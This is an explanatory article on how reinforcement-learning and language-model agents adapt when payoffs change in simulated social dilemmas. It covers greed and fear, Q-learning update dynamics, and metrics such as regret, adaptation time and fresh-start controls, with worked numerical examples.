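# How learned agents adapt when incentives change in multi-agent simulations

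## What does it mean to change the incentives of a simulated society?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several artificial agents share an environment, and each agent's rewards depend on the others' actions as well as its own. Researchers use these models as small artificial societies. They set the rewards, let the agents learn or reason, and record whether the agents come to cooperate or exploit one another. An incentive change is any change to the rewards that agents receive for the same actions, whether or not anyone tells them about it. Such changes also happen in real systems, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) lists degrading hardware, revised specifications and shifting market demand among the causes.

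In the smallest useful case, two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Game theorists label these payoffs R (3), P (1), T (4) and S (0), and call a game with these payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever its partner does (4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Two agents that each maximise their own reward therefore both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

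Now suppose a designer gives each agent a bonus b for every round in which it cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3 + b against a cooperator and b against a defector, while defecting still earns 4 and 1. Any bonus above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does, while a bonus of 0.5 leaves defection better in both cases. A fully informed, self-interested agent should choose accordingly, but whether a learning agent comes to do so, and how long it takes, is an empirical question.

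### Greed, fear and the three dilemmas

The two comparisons above correspond to two motives, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting on a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings, and they should be read the same way for simulated agents. A bonus of b for cooperating lowers both greed and fear by b, so b must exceed the larger of their original values before cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

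A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, or fears loss by not doing so, though all do better if all cooperate. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) give the conditions for two players. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

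The signs of greed and fear distinguish the standard games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both are positive. In Chicken, which some authors call Snowdrift, greed is positive and fear is negative. For example, with R = 3, T = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, greed is 1 and fear is −1. An agent does better to defect against a cooperator but to cooperate against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, the signs are reversed. For example, with R = 4, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, greed is −1 and fear is 1. No agent can improve on mutual cooperation, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate.

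Many simulated societies are too complex to describe with a single payoff table. In the Harvest game that Altmann and colleagues use, 12 agents collect apples worth 1 each. Regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby, and once the agents have stripped the field, nothing grows until the episode ends. No single move in such a game is "defect", so Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, applied the labels to policies, which are agents' rules for choosing actions based on what they observe. They pit cooperative and defecting policies against each other, enter the long-run rewards as R, T, S and P, and test the same inequalities. The researcher has to choose the cutoff between cooperation and defection. For Gathering, a two-player apple game, Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired a beam that temporarily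 removes its rival. When a game has more than one state, rewards can also fall without any change in incentives. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study a game with a productive and a degraded state, in which any defection leads to the degraded state, where cooperation yields a smaller benefit. The agents cause that drop themselves while the game's rules stay fixed.

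### Two kinds of agent

A tabular Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. This number estimates the reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent has no description of the game, and its state is whatever the designer lets it observe. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), the state is the agent's own previous action, so the table has four entries and the preferred action cannot depend on what a partner just did. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) uses the previous actions of both players, which gives four states and eight entries. There are 16 ways to assign preferred actions to the four states, including some that let an agent reciprocate or retaliate.

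After each action the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for s′, which is the agent's estimate of how well it can do from there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old entry, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that gap the agent closes in one step.

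The agent usually chooses its actions by an ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, called the exploration rate, it picks at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry. With two actions, half of the random picks are the preferred action anyway, so when ε is 0.1 the agent takes the other action in about 5% of rounds.

An agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 that has spent a long time in mutual defection has a table entry of 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. When the designer introduces the bonus of 1.5, these entries don't change, because the agent isn't cooperating and so doesn't collect it. Eventually a random pick makes the agent cooperate against its defecting partner, and it receives 0 + 1.5. Its entry for cooperating rises from 0 to 0.15. The entry for defecting is still higher, so the agent goes back to defecting, even though cooperation has been the better choice since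 the bonus was introduced.

Some of the relevant experiments use related learners. Leibo et al. replace the table with a neural network. Baumann et al. and Altmann et al. use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. These agents still learn about an incentive only by receiving it.

To run a language-model agent, the experimenter gives a large language model a situation and a history as text and asks it to choose an action. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) have a model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and show it a payoff matrix and the last ten rounds before each decision. The prompt doesn't name the game or the opponent's strategy. It suggests that play will probably continue, though every game stops at round 30. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the game.

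Its behaviour can change all the same. In one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, switched to defection in round eight and defected in all the rounds that remained. The payoffs had not moved and the weights had not moved; only the recorded history had grown. This is in-context adaptation, a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from the contents of its prompt. (Some experimenters do retrain the model on the outcomes of its games, but that is the less common design.)

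A Q-learner's rewards enter its update rule directly, whereas a language-model agent's payoffs are usually numbers in a prompt, next to a story and an instruction, and the model may not treat them as its goal. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present the Prisoner's Dilemma as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise, and add a line describing the agent as cooperative or selfish. They acknowledge that game theory's prediction holds only if the agent cares about nothing except the stated penalties. So when a language-model agent ignores a new payoff, it may have misread the payoff or followed something else in the prompt.

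### Ways to change the payoffs

Incentive changes differ in what they do to the game. All the rows below start from the Prisoner's Dilemma of the opening example.

| Change | R | T | S | P | Greed | Fear | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Multiply everything by 10 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Add 5 to everything | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
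| Raise T to 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Cut T to 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| Raise S to 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| Bonus of 1.5 for cooperating | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No dilemma |
| Tax of 1.5 on defecting | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No dilemma |

Rescaling multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, and shifting adds the same amount to each. In theory, neither changes any best reply or equilibrium. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to fix R at 1 and P at 0 and vary only T and S. Greed is then T − 1 and fear is −S, so each game is a point on a plane with greed on one axis and fear on the other. Any change to the four payoffs moves the point unless it only rescales or shifts them.

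Some of those moves, such as raising T from 4 to 5, leave the type of game unchanged but can still matter a good deal when agents meet repeatedly. Geng and colleagues analyse Q-learners in a game where cooperating costs the agent c and gives its partner b, which is always a Prisoner's Dilemma if b exceeds c. One cooperative rule, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. They derive that this rule is stable when γ exceeds c/(b − c). With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an agent that values the future moderately can sustain cooperation. If the cost rises to 1.5, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the threshold becomes 1 and the rule is no longer stable for any γ below 1.

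Changing the type of game changes the agents' motives. Cutting T from 4 to 2 removes greed but leaves fear, so if the agents can reach mutual cooperation, neither gains by abandoning it.

Bonuses, taxes and penalties are ways for a designer to intervene, and they can have any of these effects. A payment that an agent receives whatever it does is only a shift. A bonus large enough to cancel greed but too small to cancel fear turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The bonus and the tax in the table produce identical greed and fear, but once both agents cooperate, the bonus costs the designer 3 per round and the tax costs nothing. Designers can also adjust such payments while the agents learn, as the planning agent of Baumann and colleagues does.

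Any of these changes can be announced or silent. Han and colleagues write the payoffs into the prompt, so their agents know the scale before the first move. A tabular learner cannot take in an announcement unless the designer adds a marker of the current rules to its state. Whether a language-model agent can detect a silent change depends on the history it sees. The agents in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) see past payoffs as well as past actions, so in principle they could notice if the payoffs stopped matching the ones described. They could not detect this from a list of actions alone.

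An agent can also mistake a silent change for a change in another agent's behavior. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, point out that when several agents learn at once, each one faces an environment that keeps changing because the others do. A cooperator that observes only its own rewards cannot tell whether its average reward dropped from 3 to 1.5 because the designer halved R or because its partner began to defect every other round.

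Changes can also be sudden or gradual. Altmann and colleagues tested four schedules over 4,000 rounds of training. In the first, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in the second they decayed to about 2% of it. The third multiplied rewards by ten at the start and then raised them in steps, and the fourth made them oscillate. All four rescale rewards without telling the agents, and the last also shifts them slightly. They therefore test whether learners cope with changes in the scale of rewards, but provide little evidence about whether learners cope with changes in what is rewarded.

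### Separate runs and changes within a run

Researchers compare incentives in two ways, which their summaries often fail to distinguish. Usually, they start a fresh simulation under each set of payoffs and compare the outcomes. Han and colleagues did this with ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the baseline, across 10,000 ten-round games. Each game began with an empty history and used one payoff scale throughout. Less often, researchers change the payoffs while the agents are running, as in the schedules of Altmann and colleagues.

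Separate runs show what agents learn under a single set of rewards, while a change within a run shows how agents respond after they have already adapted to different rewards. When the rewards change mid-run, agents start with a table of values learned under the old rewards, partners with settled habits, and often less exploration. Leibo and colleagues, for instance, lowered the exploration rate ε from 1.0 to 0.1 over training.

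The agents' starting point matters most when a game has more than one stable outcome, as in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Geng and colleagues started Q-learners at defection in the Stag Hunt and kept the payoffs fixed. The agents reached cooperation sooner when each update drew on fewer interactions, because small samples are noisier and the noise can move agents out of defection. If a designer turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt midway through a run, the agents enter the new game as defectors and may keep defecting for a long time, even if fresh agents with more favourable starting values would have cooperated almost at once. A researcher who compared separate runs with such fresh agents would find that the new payoffs produce cooperation, but would be wrong to apply that finding to agents that lived through the change.

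In the Gathering experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps under each of several rates of apple regrowth, in separate runs. Agents trained with scarce apples fired the beam more. The regrowth rate stayed fixed within each run, so the results don't show how agents respond when food becomes scarcer or more plentiful. When beam use shifted during training, it almost always rose, which hints that aggressive agents might not calm down when food returns. Separate runs are still useful for studying a change within a run, because fresh agents trained under the new payoffs provide a standard for judging how far the old ones have adapted.

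Language-model agents have access to past rounds only through the prompt, so the difference between the designs depends partly on how much history the experimenter includes. If payoffs changed in round 15 under Das and Dube's ten-round window, the prompt would contain none of the old rounds by round 25. Those rounds could still affect the agent indirectly, because it made its first moves after the change with them in view and its partner may still be reacting to them.

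## How is adaptation defined and measured?

When researchers report that simulated agents adapted to an incentive change, they can mean that the agents' behaviour changed, that each agent's own reward recovered, or that the group reached the outcome expected under the new rewards. In a social dilemma, agents often adapt in one of these senses but not another.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, T = 4, S = 0, P = 1 and a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating, two agents that cooperate earn 4.5 each per round. If the designer withdraws the bonus and both keep cooperating, each earns 3. If both learn to defect, as game theory predicts for self-interested players, each earns 1. The agents that learned to defect have changed their behaviour and reached the expected outcome, but each earns 2 less per round than if both had kept cooperating.

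Agents can also change their behaviour without earning more reward. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained single agents on a grid with two exits, one of which gave a reward of 4 and the other 2. They then cut the larger reward to 1 and trained the agents only near that exit, but tested them from all over the grid. One learner, Sarsa(λ), still headed for the devalued exit and collected 1. Two others changed their policies, but mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The learner that had not adapted therefore earned more reward than either of the two that had changed. For this reason, Wan and colleagues call a method adaptive only if it gets close to the best possible return both before and after the change, and they make no judgement about a method that never mastered the original task.

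In a game with several agents, the best possible return for one agent depends on what the others do, and more than one outcome may count as expected. The Stag Hunt, for example, has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If a change in incentives creates a Stag Hunt, two agents that keep defecting may count as having failed to adapt or as having had no reason to change, depending on which outcome the researcher expected.

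### Measuring behaviour

Let t₀ be the first step under the new rewards, and let c̄(t) be the share of cooperative actions over the w steps that end at t. The difference in cooperation rate is

ΔC = c̄(t_end) − c̄(t₀ − 1)

Random exploration affects the measured cooperation rate. A Q-learner that has settled on defection still cooperates sometimes when it explores, so if its exploration rate falls during the run, the cooperation rate changes even though no agent has changed its preferred action. One remedy is to pause learning at intervals and test the agents with exploration switched off. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) does this after every 1% of training. In a social dilemma, it makes sense to report the cooperation rate both with and without exploration, because each agent learns partly from its partners' random moves.

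Adaptation time is the number of steps from the change until behaviour settles near its new level. With a tolerance δ, it is

T_adapt = min { n ≥ 0 : |c̄(t₀ + m) − c̄(t_end)| ≤ δ for every m ≥ n }

The condition "for every m ≥ n" requires behaviour to stay near the new level. The time-to-threshold measure in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* records only when performance first reaches a set level. This works for a learner that improves steadily, but cooperation can fall past a threshold and then climb back.

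The window w and the tolerance δ need to be chosen together. Suppose two agents have settled at a cooperation rate of 0.35 and the window covers 100 rounds, or 200 actions. If the actions are independent, the standard error is about 0.034, so the measured rate will fall outside a tolerance of 0.05 by chance alone in roughly one window in seven. A window of 1,000 rounds reduces the standard error to about 0.011. But every window that overlaps the change mixes old behaviour with new, so a long window cannot measure how long a fast adjustment took.

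In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) measures adaptation time as the number of steps from the change until convergence, using only runs that converged both before and after the change. Because the measure excludes runs that fail to converge, a method that adapts quickly in 3 out of 10 runs and never in the other 7 would score better than one that adapts a little more slowly in all 10. Balloch also reports how often runs converged, without which adaptation times are hard to interpret.

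Even a correct adaptation time does not explain why an agent adapted quickly. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the two-exit design, scored agents by how far their performance fell short while they retrained on the whole environment. Wan and colleagues dropped this score and kept only a yes-or-no verdict, because better exploration and other factors can also shorten retraining.

Two groups can have the same cooperation rate and follow different rules. The distance between an old and a new policy captures this:

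D = Σₛ d(s) · ½ Σₐ |π_old(a | s) − π_new(a | s)|

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the weights d(s) add up to 1. With two actions, D is the average change in the probability of cooperating. For example, an agent that remembers both players' last actions might switch from win-stay, lose-shift to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The two rules prescribe different actions in two of the four states, so D is 0.5 if all states have equal weight. But if both agents always cooperate, they only visit the state of mutual cooperation, where the rules agree, so D is 0 when states are weighted by visits. Researchers should report which weights they used, because with equal weights, D includes changes that would matter only if somebody defected.

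### Measuring reward

The reward lost in the transition adds up the shortfall over the H steps after the change:

L = Σ [ r* − r(t) ], for t from t₀ to t₀ + H − 1

Here r(t) is the average reward per agent, and r* is its level once agents have settled under the new rewards. Balloch's version takes the final reward before the change and adds the area under the reward curve after it. Both measures suit a single agent whose reward drops and then recovers. In the withdrawn-bonus example, however, r* is 1 and agents earn up to 3 while they are still cooperating, so L is negative and agents gain more reward the more slowly they adapt.

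Regret compares an agent with what it could have earned. Let uₜ(a) be the reward that action a would have brought at step t, given what the other agents did, and let aₜ be the action the agent took. Static regret uses the best single action for the whole run. Dynamic regret uses the best action at each step, under the rewards then in force:

Static regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

Dynamic regret = Σₜ [ maxₐ uₜ(a) − uₜ(aₜ) ]

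Suppose the bonus is in place for 1,000 rounds and absent for the next 1,000. Cooperating is better by 0.5 per round in the first half, and defecting is better by 1 in the second. An agent that defects throughout has a static regret of 0, because defection is the best single action over the whole run. Its dynamic regret is 500, which reflects its failure to respond to the bonus.

A sum over the whole run can still hide how the agent is doing now. After 9,000 rounds with no gap and 1,000 rounds with a gap of 1, the average gap is only 0.1. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives older gaps exponentially less weight, so that the total reflects recent play. The paper analyzes two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but the weighting would work in a dilemma too.

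Dynamic regret has a more serious problem in dilemmas, because it treats the partner's actions as fixed. Against a tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, while one that always defects earns 4 once and 1 from then on. Yet the cooperator has a regret of 1 in every round, because defecting in that round would have earned 4. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that the standard definition of regret is inadequate once opponents adapt. In social dilemmas, low dynamic regret shows that agents respond to their immediate incentives, and doing so may be bad for all of them.

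### Why raw reward misleads when the scale changes

When a designer scales up payoffs, a rising reward curve may not reflect any adaptation. Multiplying all payoffs by 10, for example, raises two defectors' earnings from 1 to 10 without any change in their behavior. The same happens more slowly under Altmann and colleagues' first schedule, which increases rewards fivefold during training.

A similar problem arises with systems that learn several tasks in sequence, because rewards in different tasks can have different scales. One of the measures in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) compares the system with an expert trained on a single task. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) likewise compares an agent's reward with the final reward of agents trained to convergence on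 each task.

A ratio of this kind removes the effect of multiplying the payoffs, but not the effect of adding to them. If the reference agents cooperate and earn 3, two defectors score 1/3. Add 5 to every payoff and the same defectors score 6/8. For a game with four payoffs, a safer measure places the group's average reward between mutual defection and mutual cooperation:

g(t) = [ r(t) − Pₜ ] / [ Rₜ − Pₜ ]

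Pₜ and Rₜ are the payoffs that apply at step t. Two defectors score 0 and two cooperators score 1, even if the designer shifts or rescales the payoffs.

### Two controls

Cooperation can drift even when incentives stay the same, because agents are still learning or are exploring less. To separate this drift from the effect of the change, researchers can copy the agents at step t₀, including their tables, and continue one branch with the old rewards and another with the new ones. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests language-model agents by branching runs from a shared beginning in this way. Because the branches start with identical agents, paired comparisons also remove differences between starting populations.

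These matched runs show how much effect the change had, but to learn how much it could have had, researchers need a fresh-start reference, meaning agents trained from scratch under the new rewards. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) surveys several measures for this comparison, including initial performance, final performance and time to a threshold. It also raises the question of whether an agent's earlier training should count toward its total training time. If a society was already running when its incentives changed, that training had already happened, so a fair comparison of speed counts only the time each group spends training under the new rewards. A comparison of end points should give both groups long enough to settle.

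A gap between changed agents and fresh ones can have several causes. The changed agents may explore less, and resetting exploration in an extra set of changed runs would show how much this matters. Agents with neural networks may also suffer from plasticity loss, which *AltNet* (2025) describes as a gradual decline in the ability to adapt to new information. Because its cause is unknown, it is hard to detect directly. A tabular learner with a constant learning rate has no comparable problem, since it corrects old and new entries by the same fraction of the error.

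The reference itself may be uninformative. If half the fresh groups in a Stag Hunt end in full cooperation and half in full defection, their average cooperation rate of 0.5 describes none of them, so the researcher should report the distribution across runs. The method may also be unable to learn the new task from any starting point. Wan and colleagues can check for this with a final training phase in which the agents experience the whole environment under the new rewards.

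### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus of 1.5. Their cooperation rate is 0.80 when the designer withdraws the bonus in some of the runs.

| Runs | Cooperation rate | Reward per agent per round | Dynamic regret per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged controls (bonus kept) | 0.75 | 3.63 | 0.13 |
| Changed runs (bonus withdrawn) | 0.35 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
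| Fresh-start runs (never a bonus) | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

A plain before-and-after comparison gives 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45. But cooperation also fell by 0.05 in the controls, so the effect of the withdrawal is 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40. Full adjustment to the fresh-start level would have been 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55. The completed share is therefore

(C_changed − C_control) / (C_fresh − C_control) = −0.40 / −0.55 ≈ 0.73

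The agents completed about 73% of the adjustment. A before-and-after estimate, which ignores the controls, would have been −0.45/−0.60, or 75%. The two figures are close only because cooperation in the controls drifted little. If it had fallen to 0.50, the completed share would have been −0.15/−0.30, or 50%, but the before-and-after estimate would still have been 75%.

The share is a rough estimate. If each of the three end rates has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 86%. When the fresh-start and control rates are close together, the denominator is near zero and the share is meaningless, so researchers should always report the three rates as well.

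Measured by reward, the changed agents instead appear to have adapted better than the fresh ones. The average payoff in this game without a bonus is 1 + 2C, where C is the cooperation rate, so the changed agents earn more because they have adjusted less. Dynamic regret ranks the agents the same way as the cooperation rates do, since each act of cooperation now lowers the agent's own payoff by 1.

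### Why the target moves

The level of behaviour that agents adapt towards, treated as fixed so far, can itself move, because each agent's best action can depend on what the others do, and they are adjusting too. If a change in payoffs puts two cooperating agents in a game of Chicken, both may learn to defect, find that cooperating gives a higher payoff when the other defects, and move back towards cooperation. Each agent's best action changes again, even though the designer has changed nothing further.

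For this reason, theorists often measure how far the whole group is from equilibrium under the current payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser notion. It is a pattern of joint play, possibly with coordinated choices, in which no agent would do better on average by committing to one fixed action. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, split a run into stretches with constant payoffs and define

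Tracking error = Σₖ (length of stretch k) × (distance between play in stretch k and the equilibria of its game)

In an example from Crippa and colleagues, two sellers each choose between a price of 1 and a price of 2, and see only their own earnings. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price, and each seller's best choice changes from the high price to the low one, whatever the rival does. In the first simulation, the sellers used Exp3, an algorithm that guarantees low static regret. They converged to the high price in the first half but failed to converge to the low price in the second. Sellers using Exp3S, a variant that keeps returning some weight to every action, tracked the best price in both halves.

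In this example, sellers that successfully track the shift end up poorer than if both had kept the old, high price. Under the demand formula, two sellers each earn about 0.77 per customer after the shift if both charge the high price, and 0.47 if both charge the low one. But a seller that undercuts alone earns 0.78 and leaves its rival with 0.27, so the shift has created a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Crippa and colleagues prove conditions under which tracking succeeds. They compare each player with the best sequence of actions in hindsight, subject to a limit on the number of switches. In games where every player has one action that is best whatever the others do, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average tracking error goes to zero if every player's average regret against this benchmark does. The result holds if the limit is at least the number of payoff changes and becomes a vanishing fraction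 of the rounds as the run gets longer. One player whose average regret does not go to zero can keep the error large, even if every other player's regret does. In games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the players need a stronger property, under which good performance in one stretch cannot make up for regret in another. Exp3S has this property with suitable settings, as does any algorithm with low static regret that restarts often enough.

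This guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't limit how long agents take to adapt to a single change. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the group will reach. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a group stuck in mutual defection has a tracking error of zero.

The speed of change also matters. Krishnamurthy, Namvar Gharehshiran and Hamdi (2014), in *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks*, study games whose payoffs switch at random between a finite number of versions, which the agents do not observe. The agents learn by regret matching with a constant step size ε. Under this rule, an agent is more likely to switch to another action the more that action would have improved its past payoffs. The theorem assumes that payoffs switch on the same timescale as the agents learn, so with ε = 0.01 each version would last at least 100 rounds on average. In the limit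 of small ε and long runs, joint play then tracks the changing set of correlated equilibria, which meet a stricter condition than coarse correlated equilibria. Tracking is impossible if payoffs change much faster than the agents learn.

In *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) measure adaptation by adding up, over T episodes, the most that any agent could gain in each one by changing its own policy. If the game changes L times, their algorithms keep this total to the order of L^(1/4) T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Sixteen times as many changes only double the bound. The bound holds only if every agent runs the algorithm, so an agent whose partners do something else has no guarantee.

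Checking for a change loses more reward when several agents are involved. If an action has been earning D less than the best one, a single agent needs about 1/D² trials to test whether that action has become the best. It loses D on each trial, or about 1/D in total. With several agents, one agent's test can move the joint play far from equilibrium, so the loss per trial may be on the order of 1, which raises the total to about 1/D². For D = 0.1, the total loss is about 100 instead of 10.

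None of these results covers an ordinary ε-greedy Q-learner. With a fixed exploration rate, it keeps taking the worse action in some rounds, so its average regret never reaches zero. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to remove that regret, the learner stops trying the actions that would reveal the next change.

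## How do tabular Q-learners revise their policies when rewards change?

A new reward affects a tabular Q-learner only once it takes the action that earns that reward, so how fast the learner revises its policy depends heavily on which action's reward has changed.

In a simple example, a single learner has two actions, C and D, with no states and no discounting (γ = 0). Its learning rate α and exploration rate ε are both 0.1, so it takes its preferred action on 95% of steps and the other on 5%. It has learned that C gives a reward of 3 and D gives a reward of 4, so it prefers D.

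Suppose the reward for D drops to 1. Each trial of D closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the table entry and the new reward, so after n trials

Q(D) = 1 + 3(0.9)ⁿ

Q(D) falls to 3.70, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97. After four trials of D, it is below Q(C), and the learner switches to C. The learner was choosing D almost every time, so these trials take only four or five steps.

Now suppose that D still pays 4 but C rises to 5. After n trials of C,

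Q(C) = 5 − 2(0.9)ⁿ

This passes 4 on the seventh trial. But the learner tries C on only 5% of steps, so seven trials take about 140 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 50.

Most of the difference comes from how often the learner tries each action. If C rose by 3, matching the fall in D, four trials of C would be enough, but they would still take about 80 steps. The learner responds much sooner to a worse outcome from its usual action than to a better outcome from one it rarely tries.

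In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a tax of 1.5 on defecting changes the preference of a learner stuck in mutual defection much faster than a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating, although both leave the same greed and fear. Either measure needs 11 trials of the action it targets, which take about 12 steps for defection under the tax and about 220 steps for cooperation under the bonus.

### How the learner's settings affect its speed

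The next table shows the average number of steps before the same learner changes its preferred action, under different settings.

| Learner | D falls from 4 to 1 | C rises from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 4 | 140 |
| α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 40 |
| α = 0.1, ε = 0.2 | 4 | 70 |
| α = 0.1, ε halves every 100 steps after the change | 4 | Never, in about 40% of runs |
| Each entry is the plain average of all past rewards, after 1,000 steps | 500 | 1,020 |

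A higher learning rate speeds up both responses, but it also makes the entries noisier when rewards vary at random. An entry's long-run standard deviation is about 23% of a single reward's when α = 0.1 and about 58% when α = 0.5. More exploration helps the learner discover that a neglected action has improved, but it also makes the learner take the worse action more often throughout the run.

If exploration declines over time, the learner may never respond to the change in rewards. With ε halving every 100 steps, it can expect only about seven more trials of C in the rest of the run, and it needs seven to respond. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* raises this problem for pricing algorithms, since many studies let exploration decline so that prices settle.

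If the learning rate instead declines on the simplest schedule, it is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, which makes each entry the plain average of all past rewards for that action. After 1,000 steps the learner has about 950 old rewards of 4 for D and needs about 475 rewards of 1 to pull that average below 3. The longer the learner has been running, the longer it takes to adapt. The gap between the two responses shrinks to a factor of two, because the learner has to outweigh only about 50 old rewards for C.

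Q-learners adapt more slowly when their entries include discounted future rewards. With γ = 0.9, the starting entries are 40 for D and 39 for C. When D's reward drops to 1, the learner still switches after four trials, but its entry for C is now too high because it includes future rewards from when D paid 4. Each trial of C lowers that entry until D's is higher again. The learner goes back and forth while the entries fall towards 30 for C and 28 for D. At first it takes D on about a quarter of steps, and it needs roughly 240 steps to reach the 5% that exploration alone would produce. In general, an error in the highest entry shrinks by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ) per update. Here that factor is 0.99, so halving an error takes about 69 updates, compared with about 7 when γ = 0.

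Adding states to a Q-table slows learning because each state has its own entries. Suppose two agents both defect in every state, and the state is the pair of previous actions. With ε = 0.1, both agents cooperate by accident in one round out of 400. Either agent can try cooperating after mutual cooperation only in the round that follows, so each does so about once in 8,000 rounds. If the designer makes mutual cooperation more valuable, these agents will be slow to learn that it is worth continuing.

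### When the environment reacts

Leaving out a relevant state can be worse. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studies a single learner without states that faces a partner with a hidden mood. Cooperating yields a reward of 2 when the mood is good and −0.5 when it is bad, while defecting always yields 1. If the learner cooperates, each round a good mood has a 1% chance of turning bad and a bad mood has a 5% chance of turning good. If it defects, a good mood has a 5% chance of turning bad and a bad mood never improves.

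A learner that always cooperated would find the partner in a good mood 83% of the time and earn about 1.58 per round. One that always defected would earn 1 in the long run. Compte started Q-learners in the bad mood with a slight preference for defection. Across three learning rates and four exploration rates, the learners averaged between 0.88 and 1.05.

The Q-learners could not learn the value of cooperation because a few trials are rarely enough to reveal it. With ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers defection brings about a good mood roughly once in 400 rounds, and it cooperates about once during the 20 or so rounds that the mood lasts. More exploration and faster learning help it escape defection, but they also make it abandon cooperation sooner when the good mood ends. The payoffs in each mood never changed during a run, so the learner's own behaviour caused every change in the reward for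 cooperating.

### Two learners without memory

When the partner is also learning, slow updates to the Q-value of a rarely chosen action can sustain cooperation. In *Games of Artificial Intelligence*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) gave two Q-learners 2 dollars each per round and let them contribute all of it to a common fund or none of it. The fund grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents share it equally, so R = 2g, T = 2 + g, S = g and P = 2. Greed and fear both equal 2 − g, which makes every such game a Prisoner's Dilemma, though both incentives to defect weaken as g rises.

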